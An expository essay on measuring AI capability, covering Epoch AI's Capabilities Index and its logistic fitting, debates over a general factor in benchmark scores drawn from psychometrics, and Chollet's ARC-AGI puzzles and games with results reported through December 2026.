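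The initial table had 1,324 scores, with a row for each of 179 models and a column for each of 38 benchmarks. About four in five cells were empty, even though the table excluded models with fewer than four results. A plain average of each model's scores would favour models tested only on easy benchmarks.

The method instead gives each model m a capability, C, and each benchmark b a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The predicted score is

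score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope controls how fast scores climb around that point as capability increases. Scores climb faster when the questions are about equally hard than when the benchmark mixes easy and hard ones.

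Nobody can observe capabilities, difficulties or slopes directly, so a computer estimates all of them together. It starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. A mild penalty discourages extreme values.

The estimates depend on models that link one benchmark to another. Suppose two tests both have a slope of 0.1. Model P scores 50% on the first and model Q scores 73%, which puts Q 10 points above P. Q then scores 27% on the second test, so that test's difficulty must be 10 points above Q. Model R takes only the second test and scores 50%, which puts it level with the test and 20 points above P, although P and R have no test in common. (In practice the slopes are unknown too, so the computer needs many such links.)

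The fit does not determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by convention. The scale has no maximum. Each update refits everything, so a model's ECI can shift slightly even if it has no new results.

If P happens to land at 140 on this scale, the two tests have difficulties of 140 and 160. The formula then gives:

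| Capability | Score on the test with difficulty 140 | Score on the test with difficulty 160 |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 27% | 5% |
| 150 | 73% | 27% |
| 170 | 95% | 73% |

The step from 130 to 150 adds 46 percentage points on the first test and 22 on the second. For the next step, the gains are the other way round. Progress would seem to slow to someone watching only the first test, and to speed up to someone watching only the second.

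Real scores show a similar pattern. Epoch AI recorded scores of 7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 87% for GPT-5 on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of a school mathematics competition. On FrontierMath, the increase was smaller, from 1% to 25%.

### How much one number predicts

Ho and colleagues compared the formula's predictions with actual scores using R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for. The average R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. The formula had been fitted to those same scores, which makes its predictions look more accurate than they would on new data. In a stricter check, the researchers held back a tenth of the data at a time and predicted it from the rest. The typical error was about 10 percentage points.

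An error of that size matters when two models have similar scores. In Epoch AI's data, Grok 3 and one setting of Claude Sonnet 4.5 both have an ECI of 138.07 but scored 56% and 36% respectively on OTIS Mock AIME. Ho and colleagues found a pattern in some of the prediction errors. Claude models tended to do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A principal component analysis of nearly the same data also found a second dimension of this kind.

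Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. It also publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. If a model has a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics score of 160, its mathematics results are what one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160.

Ho and colleagues also tested the scale against an external measure, the time horizons published by the evaluation group METR. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon for about 60% of the models, and it had an R² of 0.85 on the others. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had an R² of 0.75 by itself, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath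 reached 0.97, but with only about ten models.

The combined scale usually predicts horizons better than a single benchmark does. But part of the agreement between the scale and horizons would appear even if they were otherwise unrelated, because newer models tend to do better on both.

The overall trend doesn't depend heavily on which benchmarks are included. Ho and colleagues dropped random sets of benchmarks 100 times and estimated each time how fast the leading models were improving. The median was 0.54 units a year on the paper's original scale, compared with 0.55 for the full set, and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. But random removal can't correct a bias that most of the benchmarks share, and Ho and colleagues think their collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning. The weighting also depends on how the questions are grouped, so splitting one benchmark into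 two similar halves would make it count about twice as much, even with the same questions.

### Adding people to the scale

People and models don't fit very well on this single scale. Ordinary people get nearly everything right on visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI and score near chance on GPQA, while many models do the opposite. The scale can't reproduce this pattern. The logistic curve always rises and the slopes are positive, so the test-taker with the higher capability must have the higher predicted score on every benchmark.

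In 2026, researchers built a version of ECI with four axes and added nine groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. Each test-taker has four abilities, and each benchmark has four loadings, which set how much each ability counts. The formula multiplies each ability by its loading, adds the results and subtracts the benchmark's difficulty. It then applies a logistic curve whose lowest value is the score expected from guessing.

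Suppose a person has a puzzle ability of 3 and a science ability of 0, and a model has the reverse. Ignoring guessing, the person should score 88% and the model 27% on a test of difficulty 1 that draws only on puzzle ability. The scores swap on an equally hard test that draws only on science ability.

The researchers named the four axes after the benchmarks that loaded on them most purely:

- **Fluid intelligence** comes mainly from visual puzzles. Leading models were probably above average adults in the summer of 2026, but below experts.
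- **Scientific knowledge and reasoning** comes from tests such as GPQA. Leading models were probably above every human group, although these tests reward broad recall more than the ability to do research. On one chemistry test, people with PhDs in the subject scored only 43%.
- **Agentic capabilities** comes from long tasks such as software projects. Leading models were at about the level of skilled generalists.
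- **Legacy question answering** comes from older tests. People were ahead, but only because nobody had run those tests on the newest models.

This version predicted held-back scores much better than a single axis did, which is good evidence that one number leaves out something important. The placements of people are less certain. Only about 6% of the table was filled in, and fitting those scores alone produced different axes from run to run. The runs agreed on the axes only after the researchers added assumptions, for example that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill and that a new release probably improves on the one before. Even then, four out of ten runs placed leading models below average adults on fluid intelligence.

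### Equal steps and equal gains

Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes this, arguing that capability has no natural unit and that the size of each step comes from the curve the researchers chose.

Ho and colleagues' own tests support the objection. When they replaced the logistic curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, the line fitted just as well (R² of 0.868, against 0.864 for the logistic curve). On the logistic curve, going from 73% to 95% on a benchmark takes twice as much added capability as going from 50% to 73%. On the straight line, the two gains take about the same amount, and the data give no good reason to prefer either answer.

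IQ has the same problem. Makers of traditional IQ tests rank people's results and spread the ranks over a bell curve. The gap between 85 and 100 equals the gap between 130 and 145 because they built the scale that way.

Changing the curve mostly affects the finer detail, according to the essay. A bigger potential problem is that benchmarks change along with the models. Suppose progress slowed down, but the questions in each new benchmark covered a narrower range of difficulty. Small improvements would then produce large rises in score, and progress could look steady. Researchers can detect this with the ECI formula only by assuming that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, apart from being shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, they can still rank models but can't measure the distances between them.

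The same models can appear to improve steadily on a graph of ECI and at an accelerating rate on a graph of time horizons. When ECI launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. If a model with a one-hour horizon has an ECI of 130, models at 140 and 150 would have horizons of about 4 and 16 hours. Each step is 10 ECI points, but the first adds about 3 hours and the second about 12.

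People's impressions don't settle which is right. When Ho and colleagues included older data, they got about 0.6 units for the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 1.0 for the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, although many people had found the first more impressive. They suggest that there may be too little early data, or that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the second step feel smaller. The essay's simpler explanation is that nobody had a good reason to expect the units to match impressions.

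Ratios between scores are even less meaningful than distances, because the zero point is arbitrary. For example, GPT-5's score is about 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on the ECI scale and about 46% higher on the scale in the original paper.

Stretching the scale doesn't change the order of the models, so a clear lead in ECI is still evidence that one model is better than another across the benchmarks included. Some comparisons of distance also stay the same. If GPT-4o falls between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the gap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 must be larger than the gap from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. Predictions about a specific test are also unaffected, because the percentage of correct answers doesn't depend on how the capability scale is numbered. Claims that progress was twice as fast this year as last are much weaker unless they also hold for other reasonable curves and sets of benchmarks. For questions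 about the size of an improvement, the essay recommends quantities that already have a unit people care about, such as what customers will pay for a better model.

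## Why scores on different benchmarks rise together

Composite scores work as well as they do because results on different benchmarks are closely related. Models that do well on school mathematics problems tend to do well on questions about law, history and medicine. This is surprising if the benchmarks measure different abilities. Psychologists have argued for over a century about the same pattern in people, and much of what they have learned about interpreting it applies to models too.

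### Correlations and the general factor

Psychologists call it the positive manifold when every pair of tests in a battery correlates positively. In 1904, Charles Spearman observed this in people's scores on mental tests and proposed that a single general intelligence, or g, caused it.

A correlation of 1 means scores on two tests rise and fall in perfect step, and a correlation of 0 means they have no linear relationship. Among people, the average correlation between mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance in scores.

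The correlations among language models are higher. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) compared 591 models on 12 tests. Three of these tests make a small example: GSM8K; HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short scene; and a health test that combines four MMLU subjects, including medical genetics.

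| | GSM8K | HellaSwag | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| HellaSwag | 0.58 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Health | 0.75 | 0.83 | 1 |

Principal component analysis finds the best single summary of scores like these. It first rescales each test to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that no test dominates just because its scores are more spread out. It then finds the weights that make the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights alone would increase the differences. Here the weights are 0.55 for GSM8K, 0.57 for HellaSwag and 0.61 for health. The weighted total is called the first component, and it accounts for 81% of the variance in the three tests. With three unrelated tests it would account for 33%. The second component is the best summary of the remaining variance, and so on.

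The 81% contains less information than it seems to. If k tests all have the same correlation r with each other, the first component's share of the variance is

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

The average correlation in the table is 0.72, and putting that into the formula also gives 81%. The first component's share of the variance therefore mostly restates the average correlation. It also depends on the number of tests. If every correlation is 0.5, the first component accounts for 67% of the variance in three tests but only 54% in twelve.

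Even unrelated tests produce a first component, because some weighted total of the scores always varies the most. Researchers therefore use parallel analysis, which repeats the calculation on random datasets of the same size, often made by shuffling each test's scores among the models. They keep a component only if it explains more variance than the matching component in nearly all of the random datasets.

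### Summaries and causes

When statisticians say a component "explains" variance, they mean only that it summarises the scores well. A price index summarises the prices in a country's shops without causing any of them. Krakauer makes this distinction for intelligence. Psychometric g is the statistical regularity, which hardly anyone disputes. Psychological g would be a real capacity, such as mental energy or the speed of the nervous system, that makes the scores correlate. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), a factor analysis of model scores, likewise treats the analogy with psychology as mathematical and not cognitive.

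The English psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a positive manifold can appear without any general ability. Suppose that a mind has 1,000 small, independent abilities, and each test draws on a random 500 of them. Two tests will share about 250, half of what each one uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5, which is roughly the figure for people. Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 for models, which in this set-up would require each test to use 73% of the small abilities. This could be true of language models, because nearly every benchmark requires a model to parse English, follow instructions and give its answer in the right format.

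Van der Maas and colleagues proposed the mutualism account in 2006. In this account, abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because they help each other grow. For example, a child who reads well picks up more vocabulary, which makes further reading easier. If people's potentials for reading and for reasoning are unrelated and equally variable, and each ability ends up at its own potential plus a quarter of the other ability's final level, the two abilities will correlate at 0.47, again close to the human figure.

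All three accounts predict positive correlations, so finding them in language models does not show which account is right. The accounts differ on what would happen to other abilities if someone directly changed only one. Developers can run that experiment on models, which psychologists can rarely do with people.

### Studies of the general factor in models

An early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. It found three factors, which roughly correspond to comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, and concluded that capabilities were not monolithic. Later studies with more models have mostly found one large factor.

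Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. They removed near-copies, which left 591. Looser filters that kept 1,599 or 2,415 models gave very similar results. All the correlations between tests were positive, ranging from 0.35 to 0.99 with an average of 0.73. Ilić and Gignac had expected to find four distinct abilities below the general factor, as in theories of human intelligence, but a statistical model with that structure didn't produce a usable solution. They settled on one with a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variance and a weaker factor for knowledge and reading.

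The tests explain part of the difference between models and people. A model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, so its scores contain less of the random noise that lowers correlations. Among the six shortest tests, each with 53 questions or fewer, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests also covered a narrower range than a good human battery. Nine of the 12 used questions from MMLU, and none tested spatial ability.

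Low correlations can also mislead. The lowest in the table, 0.35, is between two sets of elementary mathematics questions from the same part of MMLU. Models averaged 33% and 31% on them, and guessing would earn 25%. Most models were probably guessing a lot, so the low correlation is poor evidence that the two sets test different abilities.

Ilić and Gignac used the term "artificial general ability" instead of "artificial general intelligence". They left open whether the models were showing intelligence, which they tie to novel tasks, or achievement, meaning expertise in material the models had learned. *Defining Intelligence*, an earlier paper that Gignac co-wrote, judged that the evidence favoured achievement, and Krakauer reads the 591-model study the same way. Achievement seems the safer interpretation because the test battery was made up largely of exam questions.

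The pattern isn't peculiar to that leaderboard:

- Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, used Artificial Analysis's results for 156 models on ten benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark correlated with it at more than 0.76.
- *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70% for one factor in another large dataset. Up to three components were larger than chance would produce.
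- Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks by how they rank models. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

Kearns argues that two mathematics benchmarks should correlate more with each other than either does with a history quiz. If they don't, researchers have little evidence that the benchmarks measure anything specifically mathematical. The gap of 0.11 between Epoch AI's two figures leaves some room for separate abilities, but not much. Some of Epoch AI's individual correlations are uncertain, because a pair of benchmarks could qualify with as few as five models in common.

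Haznitrama and colleagues also tried tests that clinicians use on people, including one made up of visual pattern puzzles like those in an IQ test. Its correlation with the average of 11 standard benchmarks was only 0.09, which would be an important exception to the positive manifold. However, they had results for at most ten models, and with ten the margin of error runs from about −0.57 to 0.68. The true correlation could therefore be as high as Epoch AI's median for benchmarks in different categories.

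In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six structures that might underlie the general factor, using answers to individual questions from over 4,000 models on six benchmarks. In the one they preferred, each answer depends on a general ability and a separate ability specific to the benchmark. This structure matched the correlations between questions better than treating the benchmarks as unrelated, and it predicted held-back answers better than a general factor alone. A more flexible structure matched the correlations slightly better but predicted the held-back answers much less accurately, a typical sign of overfitting.

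A tenfold increase in parameters raised the general factor by 1.05 units on its scale and left the factor for IFEval, a test of following instructions, almost unchanged (−0.08). Models set up for instruction-following scored 1.82 units higher on the IFEval factor and slightly lower on the general one. So the general factor rises with model size, but developers can also improve at least one ability largely on its own.

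The specific factors matter most at the top of the leaderboard. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by the general factor alone and adjusted for differences in how people had made and submitted them, about 90% of the top tenth stayed there, but only one model from the original top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

The benchmark names were only a rough guide to what the questions shared. Some of the structures still fitted well after Hardy and colleagues randomly shuffled the questions among benchmarks. The sample of 4,000 models is also less varied than its size suggests, because many are modified versions of a few base models.

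### Removing release date

Benchmark scores correlate partly because newer models are better than older ones. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time horizons, which cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any test would rank GPT-2 XL below Opus 4.5, so including both models raises the correlations between tests.

Krakauer made the most direct attempt to remove this effect. The data covered 39 models and 14 benchmarks, but only 19 models had scores on all five main benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, GPQA Diamond, MATH (competition problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). Across these 19, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.88 by the formula above.

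Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only how far each model scored above or below the line. Release date accounted for between 47% (on GSM8K) and 72% (on GPQA Diamond) of the variance in scores. With that trend removed, all ten pairs of benchmarks still correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.71, and the first component still accounted for 77% of the remaining variance. So a model that was unusually good at programming for its date was usually also unusually good at science questions.

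This is good evidence that the positive manifold isn't just a by-product of time passing, but it doesn't show what else is responsible. Models released in the same month can differ enormously in training budget, and a bigger budget could raise every score.

Krakauer also argues in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the general factor has weakened. On four of the benchmarks, the first component's share was 92% for the eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for the seven from the next six months, and 64% for the four later ones. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of the seven-model group, so that any relationship was accidental, about one shuffle in twenty gave a first component of 64% or more. Accidental components would tend to be larger with only four models, so we can conclude almost nothing from the 64% figure.

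The drop from 92% to 80% could be real. Krakauer's preferred explanation is that developers began to specialise, but benchmark saturation could also explain it. GSM8K was already close to saturation by then. As more models approach a test's maximum score, the remaining differences between them are increasingly noise, and the test's correlations with other tests fall. Krakauer acknowledges that the evidence for a second dimension after September 2024 is only suggestive. No second component passed parallel analysis in any of the groups large enough to test.

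### Negative correlations that follow from arithmetic

Krakauer also subtracted the first component from every score and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations turned negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer calls this suppression and concludes that the general factor hides specialised abilities that trade off against one another.

The average would have been near that value whatever the models were like. All five benchmarks have almost the same weight in the first component (0.44 to 0.46), so subtracting that component is almost the same as subtracting each model's own average. What remains of a model's five scores adds up to roughly zero, so a model that is above its own average on some tests must be below it on others.

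The expected correlation follows from this. Call the leftovers e₁ to e₅, and suppose that each has variance s² and that the average correlation between them is r. A sum that is always zero has no variance, and the variance of a sum is the five variances plus the covariances of the 20 ordered pairs:

0 = 5s² + 20rs²

Solving this gives r = −1/4, or −1/(k − 1) for k tests. The reported −0.24 is almost exactly the value the arithmetic gives, so it is no evidence of trade-offs. A teacher who subtracted each pupil's average from their marks in five subjects would get the same result.

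The arithmetic determines only the average leftover correlation, so the individual correlations could still be informative. The leftover correlation was 0.59 between MATH and GPQA Diamond, 0.53 between GSM8K and HumanEval, and −0.80 between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. Krakauer interprets this pattern as a split between reasoning and routine execution.

It could equally be a split between hard tests and easy ones. Scores on easy tests rise early and then flatten, while scores on hard tests rise late, as on the S-shaped curves behind the ECI. Principal component analysis fits only straight-line relationships, so it groups easy tests together and hard tests together even if the models differ in only one ability. The component that separates the two groups accounts for less than 7% of the variance, well below what chance would produce.

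### Separating size from ability

Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's number of parameters and its score on the general factor. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that. A straight-line fit on size accounts for 29% of the variation in the general factor (0.54 squared).

Kearns suspected that the general factor in such studies is a stand-in for model size. The thesis uses 4,395 models from a later version of the same leaderboard and 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark that includes logic puzzles, date calculations and sarcasm detection. The average correlation between scores on the different sets was 0.64. When Kearns predicted each score from the number of parameters and correlated the prediction errors instead, the average fell to 0.48. Size therefore accounts for some of the positive manifold, but the remaining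 correlations are about as strong as those in people.

Parameter count also leaves out the amount of training data, so some of the remaining 0.48 may still be scale.

Kearns goes further and calls the general factor illusory. A standard factor analysis of the 19 sets produced one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance. Kearns's own model lets a language model's size affect its abilities and replaces the straight-line relationship between ability and score with an S-shaped one. That model produced three main factors, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

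Kearns changed two things at once, using an S-shaped curve and adding a size term. The thesis also includes a version with the curve but no size term, and its main factors had shares of 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as with both changes. So the curve broke up the dominant factor, and adding size made almost no difference to the split. A general ability could still lie behind the new factors, because they are free to correlate with each other. The original dominant factor also had an R² of 0.47 with size, which leaves about half of its variation unexplained by size.

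These results show that the number of factors depends on the curve researchers assume, as do the distances between models on the ECI scale. But the results don't establish that the general factor is just model size.

### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that could produce the same correlations between benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that one ability, and raising it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, developers have to work separately on many unrelated abilities. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do everything and developers fund work on all of these abilities.

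Both views have precedents. AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else, as we would expect on the contingent view. When developers began training language models on large amounts of ordinary web text, the models overtook specialised systems at one language task after another, which fits the deep view better.

Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on the data behind the ECI. The first component accounted for about half of the variance and had positive weights on the benchmarks that contributed most to it. The second component was only borderline significant. It had positive weights on computer-use and office tasks, and negative weights on video questions and the hardest mathematics. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic has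 concentrated on coding and computer use, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI counts this as slight evidence for the contingent world.

The other possible causes of the correlations fit these two worlds unevenly.

Scores would rise with release date whether the correlation between benchmarks is deep or contingent, so it is more useful to know that one component still explains 77% of the variance after the time trend is removed. This is easy to explain if the correlation is deep, but it could also happen if the correlation is contingent and only some developers have the resources to work on everything.

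**Model size.** Larger models tend to score higher in both law and chemistry, even though nobody adds parameters for either subject. Separate abilities could explain this, although the deep world seems a better fit at first sight. A larger model has room for more separate facts and skills. In Thomson's terms, it would have more of the 1,000 small abilities, so its scores would rise in many subjects without any single ability behind them.

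**Shared training data.** Krakauer lists overlapping internet text as a possible source of the correlations, but the overlap can't produce them by itself. If every model had learned from the same text, that text wouldn't explain why some models are better than others. Differences in the amount and quality of the data could explain the correlations, because web text mixes many subjects. A developer who collects more of it, or cleans it better, improves the model's knowledge of history and its arithmetic at the same time. In the contingent world, scores could therefore rise together without anyone working on each subject individually.

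The contingent explanation is that scores rise together because **developers improve everything at once**. The best evidence for it comes from cases where they didn't, such as Claudiness. Hardy and colleagues' instruction-following factor is stronger evidence than Claudiness, because it comes from thousands of models and responds to tuning but hardly at all to size. Epoch AI also points to the money developers spend on specialised training data for particular industries, which would be largely wasted if a single ability governed everything.

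The strictest version of the deep world is probably false. Four axes predicted held-back ECI scores much better than one did, and one ability can't account for the instruction-following results. The strictest version of the contingent world also looks doubtful, because early language models did well at tasks nobody had trained them for. A world like Thomson's or the mutualists' lies between the two. It has no single general ability, but tasks share enough parts that work on one helps with others. For forecasting what models will be able to do, how far improvements spread matters more than whether a single ability causes the spread.

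### Observations that would tell them apart

Epoch AI suggests taking an unusual benchmark that models have not seen in training and checking whether its scores correlate with the general component. The correlation should be about as strong as for any other benchmark in the deep world, but weak in the contingent world, because no developer has paid to improve that ability. The models would need to be similar in size and release date, since differences in either could produce some correlation in both worlds. A test with about 15 models would distinguish a correlation of 0.68 from zero four times out of five.

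Choosing the benchmark is the difficult part, because outsiders don't know what was in a model's training data and so can't be sure which tasks are unusual for it. Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks get more attention when leading models do badly on them, which would make exceptions to the general pattern look more common than they are. Haznitrama and colleagues used visual puzzles, which are the right kind of test, but they tested too few models to settle the matter.

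Another approach is to compare how well a profile of abilities and a single general score predict results on new tasks. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* describes ADeLe, which rates both tasks and models on a set of broad abilities and uses the match to make these predictions. If scores rise together because of a single general ability, the profile should predict no better than the single score.

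An experiment would be more direct than either, and developers are best placed to run it. They could take two copies of the same model, give one a large amount of extra training in a single field, such as accounting, and give the other the same amount of general text. They would then test both on tasks unrelated to accounting. In the deep world, training that made the model much better at accounting should also raise its scores on chemistry and translation, while in the contingent world only its accounting scores should improve. If tasks share parts, the gains should be largest on similar work, such as tax questions or spreadsheets, and shrink as the tasks become less alike.

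## Testing models on tasks they have not seen

Researchers could more easily tell whether rising scores come from one deep ability or from many separately trained ones if they had tasks that no developer had trained for. François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, and measuring that also requires such tasks. *On the Measure of Intelligence*, written while he was at Google, came with a set of puzzles that has since grown into the ARC-AGI benchmarks.

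### Skill that developers can buy

A benchmark score shows skill, which developers can increase without making a system better at learning. They can build in their own knowledge, as Deep Blue's engineers did for chess, or add training data. For example, a program could store millions of situations from a video game, each with a good move. In a new situation, it would find the most similar stored one and copy the move. With enough stored situations it could play very well, but it still could not play any other game.

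OpenAI Five practised the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players. Within days of its public release, people well below champion level had found ways to beat it reliably. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

Chollet's measure therefore divides what a system achieves by what it was given. For a single task, a simplified version is

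intelligence = skill × G / (P + E)

P is prior knowledge, the share of the solution the system has before practising. E is experience, the share it gains from practice. G is generalisation difficulty, the share it still has to work out because the test differs from the practice.

Suppose two systems both solve a task perfectly. The first started with 10% of the solution and got 30% from practice, which left 60% to work out, so its intelligence score is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The second started with 50% and got 40% from practice, so its score is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. The first system is more than 13 times as intelligent on this measure, even though both did equally well on the task. The full formula averages over many tasks, weighted by how much people value each one, and over the different courses of practice a system might have.

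Chollet defines the shares by the length of computer programs. G is zero if the shortest program that gets every practice example right also solves the test, and close to 1 if a programmer would have to rewrite most of that program. Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because no general method can find the shortest program for a task, but it suggests how to design a test. If all test-takers have about the same relevant knowledge and see the same few examples, P and E are roughly equal for everyone, and the score alone is a fair guide to efficiency. Only relevant knowledge counts, so when a model that has read most of the internet solves a puzzle about shapes, its knowledge of French history barely lowers its measured efficiency.

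*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, doubts that intelligence in the everyday sense is just efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one. For someone who wants to use a model for a familiar task, skill that comes from extensive training data or built-in knowledge is as good as any other kind.

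### A worked puzzle

Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, each an input and its output, and then a new input. The test-taker has to work out the rule and build the missing output from scratch, including its size. Grids are up to 30 by 30 cells, each cell is one of ten colours, and one wrong cell makes the answer wrong. The puzzles use no words or facts about the world. They assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, which people have from very early childhood. It covers the ideas that objects hold together and persist and that some things pursue goals, along with basic counting and geometry.

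Models usually receive the colours as numbers. Here is a made-up miniature, based on one of Chollet's puzzles, in which 0 is empty, 1 is blue and 2 is red:

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 2 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 2 1 |
| Example 2 | 1 0 0 2 0 0 | 1 2 0 0 0 0 |
| Test | A column reading 2, 0, 0, 0, 1 from top to bottom | ? |

The first example fits the rule "move red three cells to the right", but the second rules it out because red moves two cells to the left. "Slide red along its row until it touches blue" fits both examples but fails on the test, where blue is below red. Most people would see that red moves towards blue until they touch, and answer with the column 0, 0, 0, 2, 1. The simplest rule that fits the examples has to be changed before it works on the test, which is what Chollet means by generalisation difficulty.

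### Three versions

Chollet's first set had 1,000 puzzles, 200 of them private. At least one of three people with high IQs had solved each puzzle. In a public competition in 2020, the winning program got about 20% by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Scores barely rose as language models got larger. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's summary that they went from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024.

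Scores rose with models that reason at length before answering. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which had trained on the public puzzles, scored 75.7% within a computing limit of $10,000 and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but required several steps of reasoning or several interacting rules. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for the first version. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people to make sure every puzzle could be solved.

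Systems differed in cost as well as score. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winner of the 2025 competition scored 24% at about $0.20 a puzzle. In December 2025, ARC Prize listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% for $2.20 a puzzle, and a system by the company Poetiq at 54% for $30. A year later the benchmark was close to saturation. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private puzzles and that the best, a one-person entry by Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%. These systems had to run offline on limited hardware.

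ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and isn't told what counts as winning. A model has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

A model's score on each level is the number of moves people need divided by the number the model needs, squared. A model that takes twice as many moves as people scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5. A model that finishes only the first three levels, using twice the human number of moves on each, scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 × 25%, or 10%, for the game.

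The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered it for inclusion only if at least two completed it, so a typical person might not finish them all. The human figure for each level is the median among people who completed that level, which leaves out those who got stuck. This median is still a demanding standard for a model, because everyone was playing the game for the first time.

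Leading models scored below 1% at launch. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did no better. Scores then rose quickly:

| 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | With the provider's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
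| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The July figure comes from The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the September figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figures from Faisal.

In the standard set-up, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other set-up also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories to fit in the input. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol gained from these two features. Neither feature is specific to the games, so the right-hand column is probably the better guide to what a model can do. The standard column is better for comparing companies' models under equal conditions.

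When a model uses software written for particular games, its score partly measures the skill of the people who wrote the software. A program designed at Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in one game, but in another game the model scored 0% with or without the program.

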